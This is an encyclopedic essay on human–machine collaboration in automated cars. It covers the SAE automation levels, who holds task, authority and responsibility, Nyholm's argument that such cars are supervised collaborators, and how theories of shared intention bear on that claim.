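# Human–machine collaboration in automated cars: supervision, partnership and shared goals

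## The people and tasks involved in automated driving

An automated car has software that does some or all of the steering, braking and accelerating. Automated cars range from family cars that hold their lane while the driver watches the road to taxis with nobody in the driver's seat. Newspapers and advertisers tend to call these cars "autonomous" or "self-driving", but SAE International, the engineers' association that publishes the field's standard vocabulary, lists both terms as deprecated in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). The US Department of Transportation now prefers "automated", according to Mondaq's *The Road Ahead For Driverless Vehicles* (2026).

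The choice of term matters because "autonomous" suggests a car that acts alone, and philosophers disagree about whether any car does. Some hold that even a very capable automated car works together with the humans who set its goals, supervise it and update it. Others reply that even a very capable car is an instrument, which people use but don't collaborate with. Judging between these views is hard without first knowing who does what on an ordinary trip.

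### Three layers of driving

Engineers divide driving into three layers, called strategic, tactical and operational. On a trip to the grocery store, the strategic layer includes deciding to go, picking the store and choosing to leave at five o'clock to beat the queue. The tactical layer consists of choosing manoeuvres, such as whether to overtake a cyclist, when to let a bus out and which lane to be in before a turn. The operational layer is the steering, accelerating and braking that continue throughout the trip.

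SAE International groups the tactical and operational layers into the "dynamic driving task", which covers steering, controlling speed, watching for and responding to objects and events, planning manoeuvres, and signalling to other road users. The task excludes deciding whether, when and where to travel, so SAE's scale does not assign those decisions to the car at any level, even Level 5, which covers cars that could drive in all the conditions in which humans can.

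The scale, known as J3016, has six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5, and three of them matter for the grocery trip. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), the current edition, came out in September and describes the levels in new wording. At Level 2, the car supports the driver in both steering and speed, and the driver must supervise continually and intervene when needed. At Level 3, the car drives itself under defined conditions, but a human must take the wheel after an alert or an evident malfunction. At Level 4, the car also drives itself under defined conditions, but no human has to drive to mitigate risk. SAE warns that these one-line descriptions are not the definitions, which run to many pages.

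The "defined conditions" are called the operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other circumstances for which engineers designed the automation. A system's domain might be slow motorway traffic or a mapped city centre, for example.

The levels differ most in what happens when something breaks or the car nears the edge of its domain, which the 2021 edition from SAE International describes in detail. In a Level 2 car, the driver resumes driving. A Level 3 car issues a takeover request, the signal that the human must resume driving, and continues to drive itself for at least several seconds. The human then drives or brings the car to a stable stop, which SAE calls a minimal risk condition. Some Level 3 cars can reach such a stop unaided in certain conditions, such as when the hard shoulder is clear. They are still Level 3, because a Level 4 car must be able to do this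 whenever the need arises.

| | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the trip | Human | Human | Human |
| Choosing manoeuvres and watching the road | Driver, with limited help from the car | Car | Car |
| Steering, accelerating, braking | Car, while the driver supervises | Car | Car |
| Coping when the automation cannot continue | Driver | User, after an alert or evident malfunction | Car |

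The Level 2 column is already a little out of date. Some newer driver-support systems start lane changes on their own, which is tactical work, and United Nations rules permit this as long as the car constantly monitors its driver, according to S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026). Such a car remains at Level 2 because its makers designed it for a driver who supervises. Autotypos' *Τα «επίπεδα» που θα αλλάξουν δραματικά τον τρόπο που οδηγάμε* distinguishes the levels chiefly by the work they leave to the human, and only secondarily by the number of operations the car can manage.

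An automation level also describes the feature in use at the moment, and only loosely the car itself. The same car may operate at Levels 0, 2 and 3 during a single trip.

### One trip in three vehicles

Suppose the shopper lives in a suburb, and the store lies a few streets, a stretch of motorway and a car park away.

In a supervised car, the driver enters the address, and the software steers, brakes and changes lanes while the driver watches the road, ready to correct it. Mercedes-Benz's MB.Drive Assist Pro is a system of this kind that covers a trip from point to point. In November 2026, Walford (2026) reported in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News* that it was due to reach its first American users in December, through an early-access programme in selected Californian cities. Ford's BlueCruise, which lets the driver take both hands off the wheel under certain conditions, is already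 available in Greece, according to Autotypos.

In the second vehicle, she drives the suburban streets herself, switches the automation on when she reaches the motorway, and may then take her eyes off the road. Before the exit, the car alerts her to take over again, and she drives the last stretch and parks.

Few current products fit this case. In April 2026 S&P Global found two such Level 3 systems from German makers on the market, BMW's Personal Pilot L3 and Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot, both in very limited availability. BMW was dropping its system from that year's revised 7 Series, and S&P Global expected Mercedes-Benz to do the same with the S-Class and EQS. The technology cost €6,000 to €7,000 and until recently worked only in good weather, at up to 60 km/h, on approved German motorways. Drive Pilot's limit later rose to 95 km/h. By late 2026, then, such systems are probably found mostly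 in cars that customers have already bought. The case stays in the example because it is the only arrangement in which a person is asked to stop paying attention to the road and then, at short notice, to drive.

The third vehicle is a driverless taxi, which the shopper orders by phone and never has to drive. Waymo runs such a service in the San Francisco Bay Area, where in September 2026 it was introducing rewards for riders who combine its taxis with public transport, according to Walford (2026) in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicles News*.

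### The people around the car

The shopper has a different role in each vehicle. In the supervised car she is the driver, even when her hands are off the wheel. On the motorway in the second car she is what SAE calls a "fallback-ready user", who need not watch the road but must stay able to take over. In the taxi she is a passenger.

Others take part without being in the car. A remote worker may provide remote assistance, responding to requests from the car's software or proposing a path while the car keeps driving itself, or may do remote driving, steering and braking from a distance. In August 2026 the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry body, issued guidance on how companies should train, qualify and assess remote assistance workers and design the screens they use (AVSC, 2026).

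A car with an empty driver's seat may still have a human driver, and this was true long before automated driving software existed. *Driverless Dreams* (Stayton, 2015), a history of the idea of driverless cars, describes an empty car that lurched down Broadway in New York in August 1925 while a man in the car behind controlled it by radio. When a similar "Phantom Auto" toured Milwaukee a year later, newspapers wrote about it as if it drove itself.

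Developers write the driving software, decide in which conditions it may run, and update it after the car has left the factory. A fleet operator looks after cars that run without drivers. SAE International lists many duties for the operator, including checking that each car is fit for service, sending it out, authorising trips, arranging remote assistance, making repairs and answering to the police. One company can do both jobs. In California, for example, manufacturers hold the permits and operate the cars themselves, as Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026) explains.

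Lawmakers and regulators decide which automated cars may run and on what terms. In the summer of 2026, the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, announced plans to let Zoox put up to 2,500 robotaxis a year into commercial service for two years, under an oversight scheme, according to Land Line's *Feds pave the way for more driverless vehicles* (2026). In July the agency wrote to developers about "a clear pattern" of driverless cars getting in the way of police and other emergency crews. California's legislature also addressed the problem in Senate Bill 1246, which the governor signed on September 30, 2026. The law regulates where remote drivers may be located and how the state licenses them, and it requires technicians who can go to the scene of an incident. Most of this takes effect on July 1, 2028, according to Legal 500.

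### Task, authority and responsibility

Because automated driving involves so many people, it is useful to separate three things that a lone driver in an ordinary car has all at once: the task, authority and responsibility. Whoever or whatever turns the wheel performs the task. Authority is the right to decide, so when human and machine disagree, the instruction of whoever has authority prevails. Responsibility is the obligation to answer for the result, legally or morally.

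In a supervised car, the software steers, but the driver keeps authority over it and remains legally responsible. That authority is of limited use if she can't exercise it in time. If she is looking down at her phone when a motorcyclist pulls out, she still has the right to brake but won't do so soon enough to help the motorcyclist. She also remains the driver under SAE International's J3016, which uses "role" to mean the part that the design assigns to a person, whether or not the person is watching the road.

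In the taxi, by contrast, the shopper has authority over the destination but almost none over how the car gets there. Her driving skill makes no difference, because SAE International allows designers of Level 4 cars to prevent the people inside from taking over, on the ground that this can reduce the risk of a crash. The software can also interrupt her trip. Walford's September *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News* (2026) reports that a Waymo car in San Francisco pulled itself over on September 3, 2026, after detecting what the company described as a violation.

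Responsibility is the least settled of the three. S&P Global summarises the law as making the manufacturer liable from Level 3 upwards and the driver liable at Level 2, and gives this as the main reason carmakers prefer to stop at Level 2. This is a market analyst's rule of thumb, and national laws vary. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) describes a less clear division, in which government, regulators, manufacturers and the driver may share control and responsibility.

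### Instrument, subordinate or partner

There are three broad ways to describe what the car is to the people around it.

On the instrument model, an automated car is a tool, like a lift or a washing machine. The user has a goal, engineers have built the car to serve it, and saying that the car "wants" to turn left is shorthand. The tool can be complicated. A lift passenger may have no idea how the lift works, but nobody supposes that the two collaborate. Questions of responsibility are then always about people. The difficulty, as George and colleagues note, is that the user of a simple tool can bear sole responsibility for what it does, whereas automated systems may open a responsibility gap, where it seems someone should be responsible for a harm but no one fittingly is. A defender of the model can answer that a complicated tool involves more people but is still a tool.

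In the supervised-subordinate model, the car has a larger role. It pursues goals within rules set by others, while someone else can stop it or take control. A new delivery driver with a watchful dispatcher is in roughly this position. He decides how to get round the roadworks, but he doesn't choose the parcels, and the dispatcher can call him in. The model needs a real supervisor, and in a Level 2 car the obvious candidate is the human driver. A passenger asleep in the back of a driverless taxi can't supervise it, so applying the model there would mean identifying the remote worker or the fleet operator as the supervisor and showing that they can step in.

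In the partner model, the trip is something the human and car do together, each adjusting to the other, like two people carrying a sofa downstairs. On many accounts this takes a shared intention, which makes two agents' actions a joint action rather than two separate ones, though theories differ on what a shared intention requires. George and colleagues asked drivers about something close to this in a simulator experiment, where 24 people rated from 1 to 10 whether they and the car "were working together towards the same goal". A high score would be evidence of how the ride felt to the driver, but a questionnaire for drivers can't show whether the car had a goal to share.

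Supervision and partnership can go together, as when a senior surgeon operates with a trainee, and the philosophical case for collaboration draws on that overlap. It is harder for an instrument to also be a subordinate or a partner, at least if those roles require having goals of one's own.

The SAE levels do not rank cars on a scale from instruments to partners. A level records which tasks the designers gave to the human and which to the machine, and the same division is compatible with all three models. When a driver supervises an automated car on the motorway, one observer may see her using an elaborate cruise control, another may see her overseeing an agent, and a third may see two parties keeping one car in its lane. These observers agree about every movement of the wheel but disagree about whether the software has goals and whether its part in the driving amounts to acting with someone.

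Cars at the same level can also work quite differently. The experiment by George and colleagues simulated two forms of Level 2 driving, one in which the driver and automation steered at the same time and one in which they took turns. Steering together may look more like partnership than taking turns does, but the level number does not distinguish between them.

Stayton complained in 2015 that the classifications of the day, such as the one American regulators used, had no room for research traditions that treat human and machine as a joint system or the human as a supervisor. Changes to SAE J3016 have since partly answered his complaint. *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (2024) reports that the standard began as a common vocabulary for the technology and expanded over time to recognise human roles. The 2021 revision added terms for remote support, according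 to SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021). But the standard still describes who does what. The committee that wrote the 2021 edition meant it to be "descriptive and informative rather than normative", which leaves open whether a person in an automated car has a tool, a subordinate or a partner.

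## The argument that an automated car is a supervised collaborator

Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, argues that an automated car is both a subordinate and a partner. On his view the car acts, but always with people, who start the trip, supervise it and keep the authority to change or end it. His practical concern is whom we should hold responsible when an automated car hurts somebody. Perhaps nobody would be responsible if the car acted by itself, but if it is the junior member of a team, the senior members are the obvious candidates.

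### Two crashes in 2016

Nyholm opens with two crashes. On 14 February 2016, one of Google's test cars ran into a bus in Mountain View, California. The crash caused some damage to the car but hurt nobody. Human drivers had been blamed for all earlier collisions between Google's cars and ordinary ones. This time Google accepted some of the responsibility in its accident report, and it promised to improve how its software predicts the movements of buses and other large vehicles.

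In May 2016 a Tesla Model S in "autopilot" mode hit a truck in Florida that its sensors had not detected, instantly killing the man in the car. Nyholm describes this as the first fatal crash in robotic driving. Tesla expressed sympathy for the man's family but maintained that its customer is "always in control and responsible". It also promised better sensors that would detect moving objects in strong sunlight. Nyholm takes this promise as a partial admission that the car helped to cause the death, although Tesla denied legal, and perhaps moral, responsibility for it.

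Two companies whose cars had failed to handle a large vehicle both promised to improve them, but gave opposite answers about who was responsible.

### The responsibility gap

Several philosophers had already argued that in cases like these there may be no good answer. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an aircraft controlled by an artificial intelligence that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. He asks who should stand trial. The programmers didn't choose the target, and if the system learns from experience, they could neither predict nor control its choice. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. The commanding officer sent the aircraft out, but those orders didn't determine whom it would attack. The aircraft made the decision, but no punishment could make it suffer. That leaves nobody to hold responsible, so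 Sparrow thinks using such a weapon in war would be unethical.

Danaher, in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, extends the worry to civilian machines, including automated cars. He compares machines by their "autonomous power", roughly how much they can do without human input. A landmine has very little, because it can only explode when something presses on it. A remotely piloted drone has none. A car that brakes, turns and accelerates by itself in many settings has a good deal. When such a machine kills someone, a social insurance fund can compensate the family, or the law can make some party pay whether or not it was at fault. But people also want a culpable person punished, and Danaher thinks there may be no such person. The machine lacks the mental capacities that blame requires. Its makers did not intend the harm and may not have been reckless, and they probably worked in a large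 team in which no individual controlled the result.

He calls this the retribution gap, where people want to punish someone but no one deserves punishment. *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)*, a 2020 reply, tries to discredit the retributive intuitions that contribute to the gap. Nyholm questions the machine's independence instead of these intuitions.

Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin (2014), in *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles*, reach a milder conclusion. They worry that full liability for manufacturers would stop the development of cars that could save lives. They also think it unfair to single out the user whose car happens to crash, because other users took the same risk and were luckier. They propose that all users share the cost through a tax or compulsory insurance. Nyholm's summary makes their position sound more sweeping than it is. For example, they keep manufacturers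 liable for knowingly selling a car with a serious safety defect, and they accept that drivers may have a duty to watch the road and intervene while the technology is new.

Nyholm also quotes the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh, who is willing to assume that when a person uses an automated car "all agency is entirely transferred to the machine". This is the assumption Nyholm most wants to resist. He thinks there is a responsibility gap only if this assumption, or something close to it, is true, because unpredictability alone doesn't excuse anyone. If you switch on a dangerous machine that runs on a randomising algorithm, you are responsible for the damage it causes even though you can't predict what it will do.

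Sparrow agrees that an officer who fires long-range artillery, knowing that some shells may land off target, is responsible if they do. But he worries about a weapon that acts for reasons of its own. IEET's *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*, a commentary on the debate, calls this strong autonomy, meaning that the machine acts for internal reasons and in the light of its own experience.

Sparrow and Nyholm may disagree less than it seems. Sparrow takes no position on how autonomous any existing weapon is, and on his definition a fully autonomous agent acts on ends that it has in some sense chosen. A car that gets its destination from a shopper doesn't meet that definition. This point is harder to use against Danaher, because autonomous power depends on how much a machine does without human input, regardless of who picked the goal.

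### The argument in steps

Nyholm does not number his premises, but the argument runs roughly like this:

1. A machine threatens to open a responsibility gap only if it acts as an agent, and acts independently.
2. An automated car is an agent. It pursues goals, keeps to rules and defers to a supervisor.
3. The car does not choose its own goals. Travellers, designers and lawmakers choose them.
4. An agent that pursues someone else's goal under that person's supervision is collaborating with that person.
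5. So the car collaborates with humans and does not act independently.
6. When one party to a collaboration initiates, supervises and manages it, and only that party is capable of moral responsibility, that party is responsible for what the two do.
7. So humans are responsible for what automated cars do, and what remains is to work out which humans.

Most of the controversy is about the fourth step, but the second needs explaining first because many people would deny that a car is an agent.

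### What kind of agent a car is

Nyholm classifies agents by what they can do, which philosophers call a functionalist approach. He sets aside, without rejecting, the older method of asking under what description an action is intentional and what the agent's reasons were. Even a simple robot can qualify as an agent under the functionalist approach. Nyholm borrows the philosopher Philip Pettit's example of a robot that moves around a room looking for objects of a certain shape and puts any it finds in a bucket. The robot has a goal and responds to its surroundings in pursuing it, which is enough for the most basic kind of agency.

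He then describes three more demanding kinds. Each applies within a limited domain, such as traffic.

| Kind of agency | What the agent does | Automated car | Small child | Adult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Pursues a goal, guided by a representation of its surroundings | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Principled | Does so within rules about what to do and not do | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Supervised and deferential | Does so while an authority watches who can stop it or take control | Yes | Yes | Yes |
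| Responsible | Understands criticism of its conduct, and can defend that conduct or change it | No | No | Yes |

Sport illustrates the middle two. A footballer who tries to score without handling the ball shows principled agency, and when a referee is on the pitch, that agency is also supervised. Responsible agency is social in a different way. A referee can simply order a player off, but people who discuss whether an action was right treat each other more or less as equals. They owe each other reasons, and either may hear the other's criticism and still disagree.

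The car qualifies for basic agency because it uses its sensors and an internal model of its surroundings to drive to a destination. It also qualifies for principled agency, because its engineers have programmed it to follow traffic rules, and for supervised agency because, Nyholm says, it must always defer to somebody. This may be a person in the car who can take over some or all of the driving, or the engineers who monitor the cars' performance and update them.

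He denies the car responsible agency, because it can't discuss the reasons for and against what it did or take responsibility for it. Suppose the grocery-bound car cuts in front of a cyclist. The cyclist can shout at it, and the maker can change the software, but the car can't explain itself or apologise sincerely.

A defender of the instrument model can object that robots don't desire things in the way we do. Danaher, for one, doubts that they do, though he thinks we can speak of their desires by analogy. Nyholm's approach still allows us to call the car an agent, but only in a thin sense, which should not be taken to mean more when the discussion turns to collaboration.

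### From raking leaves to driving

An agent can be supervised and still act alone. To distinguish this from supervised collaboration, Nyholm compares two cases. In one, a small child decides to play with its toys while its parents keep an eye on it. In the other, a parent tells the child to rake up leaves and watches to make sure it does so as the parent wants.

Adults are watching and can step in in both cases, but the cases differ in whose idea the activity was. The playing is the child's own activity, so Nyholm classes it as individual agency, something one does on one's own. He classes the raking as collaborative agency, something one does together with somebody else, because the child is serving the parent's goal and the parent monitors and corrects the work. This holds even though the child does most of the raking.

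Nyholm compares the car to the child with the rake. The shopper, not the car, needs groceries and chooses the destination. Designers and lawmakers decide how cautious the car should be and which traffic rules it follows. If the supervising human dislikes how it is driving, they will stop it or take over. The car does most of the work, but for other people and under their authority.

In Nyholm's scheme, a car can act only collaboratively, unlike a small child, who can also act individually, for example by playing with toys. He draws on a 2012 report by the Defense Science Board, which advises the US military. The board told commanders that no system is fully autonomous, just as no soldier is, and that humans supervise every machine to some degree.

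Sparrow and Nyholm both compare machines to children, and much of the dispute is about which kind of child a given machine resembles. Sparrow likens the autonomous weapon to a grown child who has left home, while Nyholm likens the car to a small child in the garden with a parent watching.

### Who is responsible for the collaboration

Nyholm uses the example of a bank robbery to move from collaboration to responsibility. An adult and a child rob a bank. It was the adult's idea, but the child holds the gun and carries out most of the robbery, while the adult supervises and would give orders if necessary. We hold the adult responsible because the adult initiated and managed the robbery, and is the only fully responsible agent of the two.

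He then applies the same reasoning to cars. In a case modelled on the Tesla crash, a human rides in and supervises a car that is driving itself, and would take over or give it different instructions if needed. The car does most of the work, as the child did. The human is responsible as the active supervisor, which is the answer Tesla gave.

In a case modelled on the Google crash, the designers and makers monitor the car's performance and regularly update its hardware and software until it drives the way they think it should. Here Nyholm finds it more natural to hold the designers and makers mainly responsible.

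The actual Google crash was simpler than many later cases would be, because the person in the car belonged to the organisation that built it. Nyholm also considers a private owner whose car the maker continues to monitor and update. The owner sets the end, such as getting to the grocery store, and the company determines the means. The car then collaborates with both of them, helping the owner to travel and the company to serve its customer. He admits that it is very difficult to say which of the two is more responsible, or for which aspects of the driving, and he doesn't try to settle it. Instead he offers five questions to ask about any car that is driving itself:

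- Who is supervising and controlling it?
- Who is able, at that moment, to start it, take over from it or at least stop it?
- Whose preferences about driving style does it follow?
- Who is in the better position to observe how it behaves on the road?
- Who understands how it works, at least in broad outline?

Nyholm adds that ownership and people's roles matter too, because not all responsibility comes from direct control. He gives no rule for cases in which the answers point to different people. The following year, he returned to the subject in *The Ethics of Crashes with Self-Driving Cars* (Nyholm, 2018), a survey for other philosophers.

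The robbery example makes the move to responsibility look easier than it is. The adult wanted the bank robbed, whereas nobody in either 2016 crash wanted a collision. A closer parallel would be a child who, while raking, swings round and hits a passer-by. Whether the parent is to blame depends on details that the robbery example leaves out, such as whether the parent saw the passer-by coming and whether the child had a habit of swinging the rake.

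Danaher would stress this point, because he thinks retributive blame requires that someone intended the harm, or was reckless or grossly negligent about it. The adult robber clearly meets that standard, but a driver who failed to notice a truck may not. Nyholm's argument gives a good reason to look for responsible humans, but it does not show that they will deserve punishment in proportion to the harm.

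### Whether goal-setting and oversight are enough

The fourth step of the argument says that pursuing someone else's goal under their supervision amounts to collaborating with them. Some ordinary cases seem to be counterexamples. When a teacher supervises an exam, the teacher has chosen the task and made the rules, watches the pupils, and can stop anyone who breaks the rules. But the teacher and the pupils aren't answering the questions together, which would be cheating.

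Nyholm could answer that a pupil has a goal of her own, such as a good mark, and so is more like the child with the toys. But the child with the rake may be thinking about pocket money, and it would be odd if that made the raking a solo effort. The raking probably looks like a joint activity because the child knows roughly what the parent wants done and goes along with it as something they are doing together. The child can ask where to put the leaves, or say that the corner by the shed is finished. Nyholm's definition of supervised agency requires none of this, and critics have concentrated on whether a car is capable of anything like it.

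The argument may also prove too much. A robot vacuum cleaner works to cover the floor, stays out of rooms that its owner has marked on a map, and stops when she presses a button. By Nyholm's definitions, it seems to be a supervised agent working towards her goal, and so a collaborator. Nyholm might accept this, but then a defender of the instrument model could object to little except the word "collaborator", since everyone agrees that people choose what vacuum cleaners do and can switch them off.

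Another difficulty is that the parent in the garden both sets the goal and supervises the work. When Nyholm applies the comparison to cars, he writes as if one authority did both. The argument best fits the shopper in a supervised car, because she picks the store and also watches the road.

The argument fits the other two vehicles less well. On the motorway in the second car, the shopper has set the goal but may be reading. She is like a parent who has gone indoors and asked the child to call if the rake breaks. In the driverless taxi, any oversight falls to the company, which supervises the car in pursuit of its own goal of selling her a ride. So if the taxi collaborates with anyone, it is more plausibly with the company, and the shopper is their customer. Nyholm's remark that the car helps the company provide a service already suggests this.

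The engineers' supervision may come too late to fit Nyholm's definition. He defines supervised agency as acting under an authority who can stop the agent or take control of it. Engineers who study a crash and send out new software a month later have done neither. They have changed how the car will drive next time, which is important but closer to training the car than to supervising it. Unless the engineers can also halt the car during the trip, the Google-type case does not quite meet the definition his argument relies on.

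### Supervisors who cannot step in

Nyholm defines the Tesla-type case as one in which the driver *would* take over if needed, so his verdict applies only to such drivers. It does not follow that the man who died in Florida was one of them, or that he was responsible for the crash.

Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin see a good case for requiring drivers to intervene, as long as intervention works. If automated cars cut accidents by 15 percent, they suggest, and a watchful driver would cut deaths by another 15 percent, the driver ought to watch. But they doubt that intervention will keep working. Accidents are hard to foresee, particularly without a visibly tired or angry human driver to give warning. In Germany, cars had about one injury accident for every 1.46 million kilometres travelled from 2005 to 2009. If automated cars do better, a person with nothing else to do would have to stay alert for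 an event that happens perhaps once in two million kilometres. The person might also seize the wheel when nothing was wrong and cause a crash.

Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin leave it to empirical research whether drivers can manage this. Their moral claim applies if most people can't. Publicly blaming a driver's inattention for a death implies that she could have prevented it. If she never had a real chance to, she was a supervisor in name only, and the accusation is false. They call such an accusation a form of defamation, which is especially serious when it comes from the state.

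Sparrow describes the same problem in weapons. Requiring a human to approve every decision to fire would avoid his dilemma in the short to medium term. But combat is getting faster, and he expects that people will eventually have too little time to make some decisions. Links between the operator and the weapon can also fail or come under attack.

Nyholm partly answers this by asking, in his second question, who is *currently able* to take over or stop the car. If the driver can't do so in time, that counts against blaming her, and attention moves to the company. This seems right, and it improves on asking only who was in the driver's seat.

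However, if supervision requires the ability to intervene in time, a car whose driver can't react and whose maker can only update it later has no supervisor in the seconds before a crash. On Nyholm's own account, the car's agency in those seconds is unsupervised, which weakens the case for calling it collaborative then. He could reply that supervision covers a longer period, since a parent who can't catch the rake in mid-swing is still supervising the raking. This is fair, but it supports only the conclusion that the company is responsible for how its cars generally drive. Holding the company responsible for a particular failure to brake needs a further argument, for instance that it knew of the fault and left the cars on the road.

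Nyholm limits his analysis to machines that humans can control, even if only indirectly, and can update or at least stop. He accepts that people could lose control of an advanced robot and that a genuine responsibility gap might then arise, as it might if a military robot appeared on a battlefield out of nowhere. He says such cases need a separate theory and should not shape our view of the cars we have.

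He also thinks engineers ought to keep cars and weapons within this limit. He doesn't extend his claim to every robot, and allows that people who want a robot friend or lover might reasonably prefer one with more independence.

How many cars fall within the limit depends on what "indirectly" means. If a company's ability to send out new software is enough, almost any connected product is under human control, including one that nobody could have stopped in time. If someone must be able to stop the car before it reaches the bus, the limit excludes some of the crashes the theory was meant to explain.

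## Whether a car can share an intention with a human

Nyholm's argument depends on the car and the human doing something together. Philosophers have spent several decades trying to say what it means to act together, mostly with human examples such as walking, painting a house or singing a duet. Their answers can be used to test his claim about the car.

### Walking together and walking side by side

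Bratman (2008), in *Modest Sociality and the Distinctiveness of Intention*, imagines two friends walking down Fifth Avenue with a stranger alongside them. All three walk at about the same speed without bumping into each other, and each sees what the others are doing and adjusts to it, but only the friends are walking together.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* describes a similar example from John Searle. People scattered around a park run to a shelter in the middle when it starts to rain. In a second version, the same people make the same movements, but they are dancers performing a piece set in the park, and only in this version are they doing something together.

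So coordination isn't enough for collaboration, and this matters because an automated car coordinates with everyone near it. When it slows down behind a cyclist and the cyclist moves over, each predicts the other well enough to avoid a collision, but nobody would say they are travelling together. If the car collaborates with the shopper, its relation to her must differ from its relation to the cyclist.

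Bratman thinks the difference lies in what people intend rather than merely expect. The stranger on Fifth Avenue may be quite sure that all three will reach the next corner, and set his pace accordingly, without aiming at that result. He might even be looking for a way to hold the others up. Someone who intends a result looks for ways to achieve it and rules out whatever would prevent it. A socially awkward guest may expect to offend someone at a party, but he doesn't look for ways to do it.

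### Bratman's conditions

Bratman treats intentions as parts of plans. If you plan to visit your sister in Boston next month, you need to buy a ticket, you can't also be in Paris that day, and you can decide later how to get from the airport to her house. He builds shared intentions out of ordinary individual plans like this one. In the compact form that other philosophers usually discuss, two people share an intention to do something when:

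1. Each intends that they do it.
2. Each intends that they do it because of both people's intentions, and in line with subplans that mesh.
3. All of this is common knowledge between them.

Subplans are plans for the details, and they mesh if they can all be carried out. "They do it" is deliberately broad here, so that even the stranger and the friends "walk together". Otherwise the definition would presuppose what it is supposed to explain.

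Bratman gives examples of what goes wrong when part of a shared intention is missing. In one, two mafiosi each intend that they go for a walk, but each plans to twist the other's arm and march him along. Neither intends the walk to happen through the other's intention. In another, two people intend to go to New York together, but one plans to trick the other into taking the train when he wants to drive. They respect each other's intention to go, but not each other's subplans. Common knowledge means that each knows these things and that they are out in the open, so the two can plan the trip together.

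His fuller versions add three conditions. Each person is disposed to help the other if help is needed and not too burdensome. Each keeps the intention only as long as the other does. As they act, they respond to each other in ways that serve the joint activity, whereas two soldiers fighting to the death respond closely to each other without having one. People who share an intention can have different reasons for taking part.

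In *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, Bratman says he is offering sufficient conditions for acting together and leaves open whether they are necessary. Other kinds of mental states and processes might also make it possible. So failing one of his conditions doesn't by itself show that a car can't act together with anyone. Several philosophers who apply his account treat the conditions as a full definition, which makes failing one seem more decisive than Bratman claims.

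### Obligations, we-intentions and chains of command

Margaret Gilbert thinks Bratman leaves out an essential part of shared intention, which is that each person owes it to the other to do their part. If Jack and Sue are walking together and Jack strides ahead so fast that Sue can't keep up, she is entitled to rebuke him, and Gilbert takes this to show that the obligation exists. In *Shared intention and personal intentions* (2009), she argues that people share an intention when they are jointly committed to intend something "as a body". No one can cancel such a commitment alone. She says the obligations that come with it are not moral ones, since they hold even between two raiders looting a village.

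Bratman agrees that such obligations are common but denies that they are essential. In his example, two fans of Ayn Rand still seem to be singing together even though each has told the other beforehand that there are "no obligations" to continue.

A car fits Gilbert's account poorly. If it drives too fast for the shopper, she can slow it down, but she can't remind it of what it owes her. The car has no standing to complain when she decides to stop at the pharmacy. Sebastian Köhler, a philosopher who replied to Nyholm in 2020, concludes that Gilbert's account excludes cars because only an agent capable of moral responsibility can have such obligations. But the same reasoning seems to exclude small children, including the child raking leaves in Nyholm's comparison. Anyone confident that the parent and child are raking together therefore has reason to doubt either Gilbert's account or Köhler's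 reading of it.

Searle holds that acting together requires a "we-intention", which can't be broken down into individual intentions. It exists in one person's head and has the form "we are doing this". He treats it as a basic biological phenomenon, so on his view cars don't have it. Köhler adds that dropping the biological claim would not help Nyholm much, because we can't test whether a car has an intention that can't be analysed.

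On Searle's account, a person can also have a we-intention when nobody else is taking part. You might think "we are pushing the car" when the man beside you is only leaning on it to stretch his calves. Similarly, the shopper could sincerely think "we're driving to the store" in a car that has no intentions.

Bratman also sets aside groups in which one person has authority over another, such as an orchestra with a conductor or a school trip led by a teacher. The human is in charge in Nyholm's collaborations, so Bratman's account does not cover them.

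Shapiro (2011) tries to fill the gap in *Massively Shared Agency*. He points out that firms and armies depend on authority, and that many of their members don't care about the organisation's goals. As Köhler sets it out, his extension of Bratman's account keeps the conditions for shared intention and adds a chain of command. The person in authority intends that the subordinate adopt her orders as subplans and revise his other subplans to fit. The subordinate intends to do so, and both know this.

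Cars come closer to meeting this addition than to meeting most of the other conditions. If the shopper tells the car to avoid the motorway, it adopts the order and revises its route. But Shapiro's addition only changes how the two parties' plans come to mesh, and they still need a shared intention.

Shapiro's final view is less demanding and requires only that participants accept a shared plan. The bored worker and the reluctant conscript meet this requirement, but it is less clear that the car does. A conscript who accepts the plan could have deserted instead, whereas the car just runs its software. Köhler thinks we can easily describe the car's part in the trip without supposing that it accepts a shared plan.

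### The grocery trip under Bratman's conditions

Köhler concedes to Nyholm that automated cars are agents in the thin, functional sense and that humans supervise them. He even accepts Nyholm's view of who is responsible in Nyholm's two car cases. But he denies that supervised agency amounts to collaboration.

His counterexample is Nyholm's own case of the driver supervising a car that is driving itself. Suppose the shopper gives the command, the car intends to drive to the store, and she intends to use the car to get there. Neither of them intends that *they* drive there. The car still does everything she wants from it, and she can still take over. So supervised agency can exist without a shared intention.

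That shows only that supervision doesn't guarantee collaboration. Köhler adds that most systems of this kind are unlikely to meet Bratman's conditions in the near future, because nobody needs them to. A car can get people to their destinations without meeting them. He doesn't claim that a car that met them would be impossible to build.

Köhler relies mainly on the condition that each party intends that they do it. This may not be his strongest argument, because Bratman's "they" requires so little. Suppose the driverless taxi won't set off until the shopper is on board, and its software counts the trip as complete only when she has arrived. Its goal is then that both it and the shopper get to the store. If we are willing to call the car's goals intentions, this looks a lot like intending that they go.

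But a delivery van could have the same kind of goal about a crate of oranges. The shopper's intention plays no role in the taxi's trip. The taxi would still take her to the store if she had fallen asleep, or had changed her mind and not told anyone. This resembles Bratman's mafia case, except that no one is coerced. The requirement that each party's intention work through the other's therefore gives Köhler a better argument than the one he relies on.

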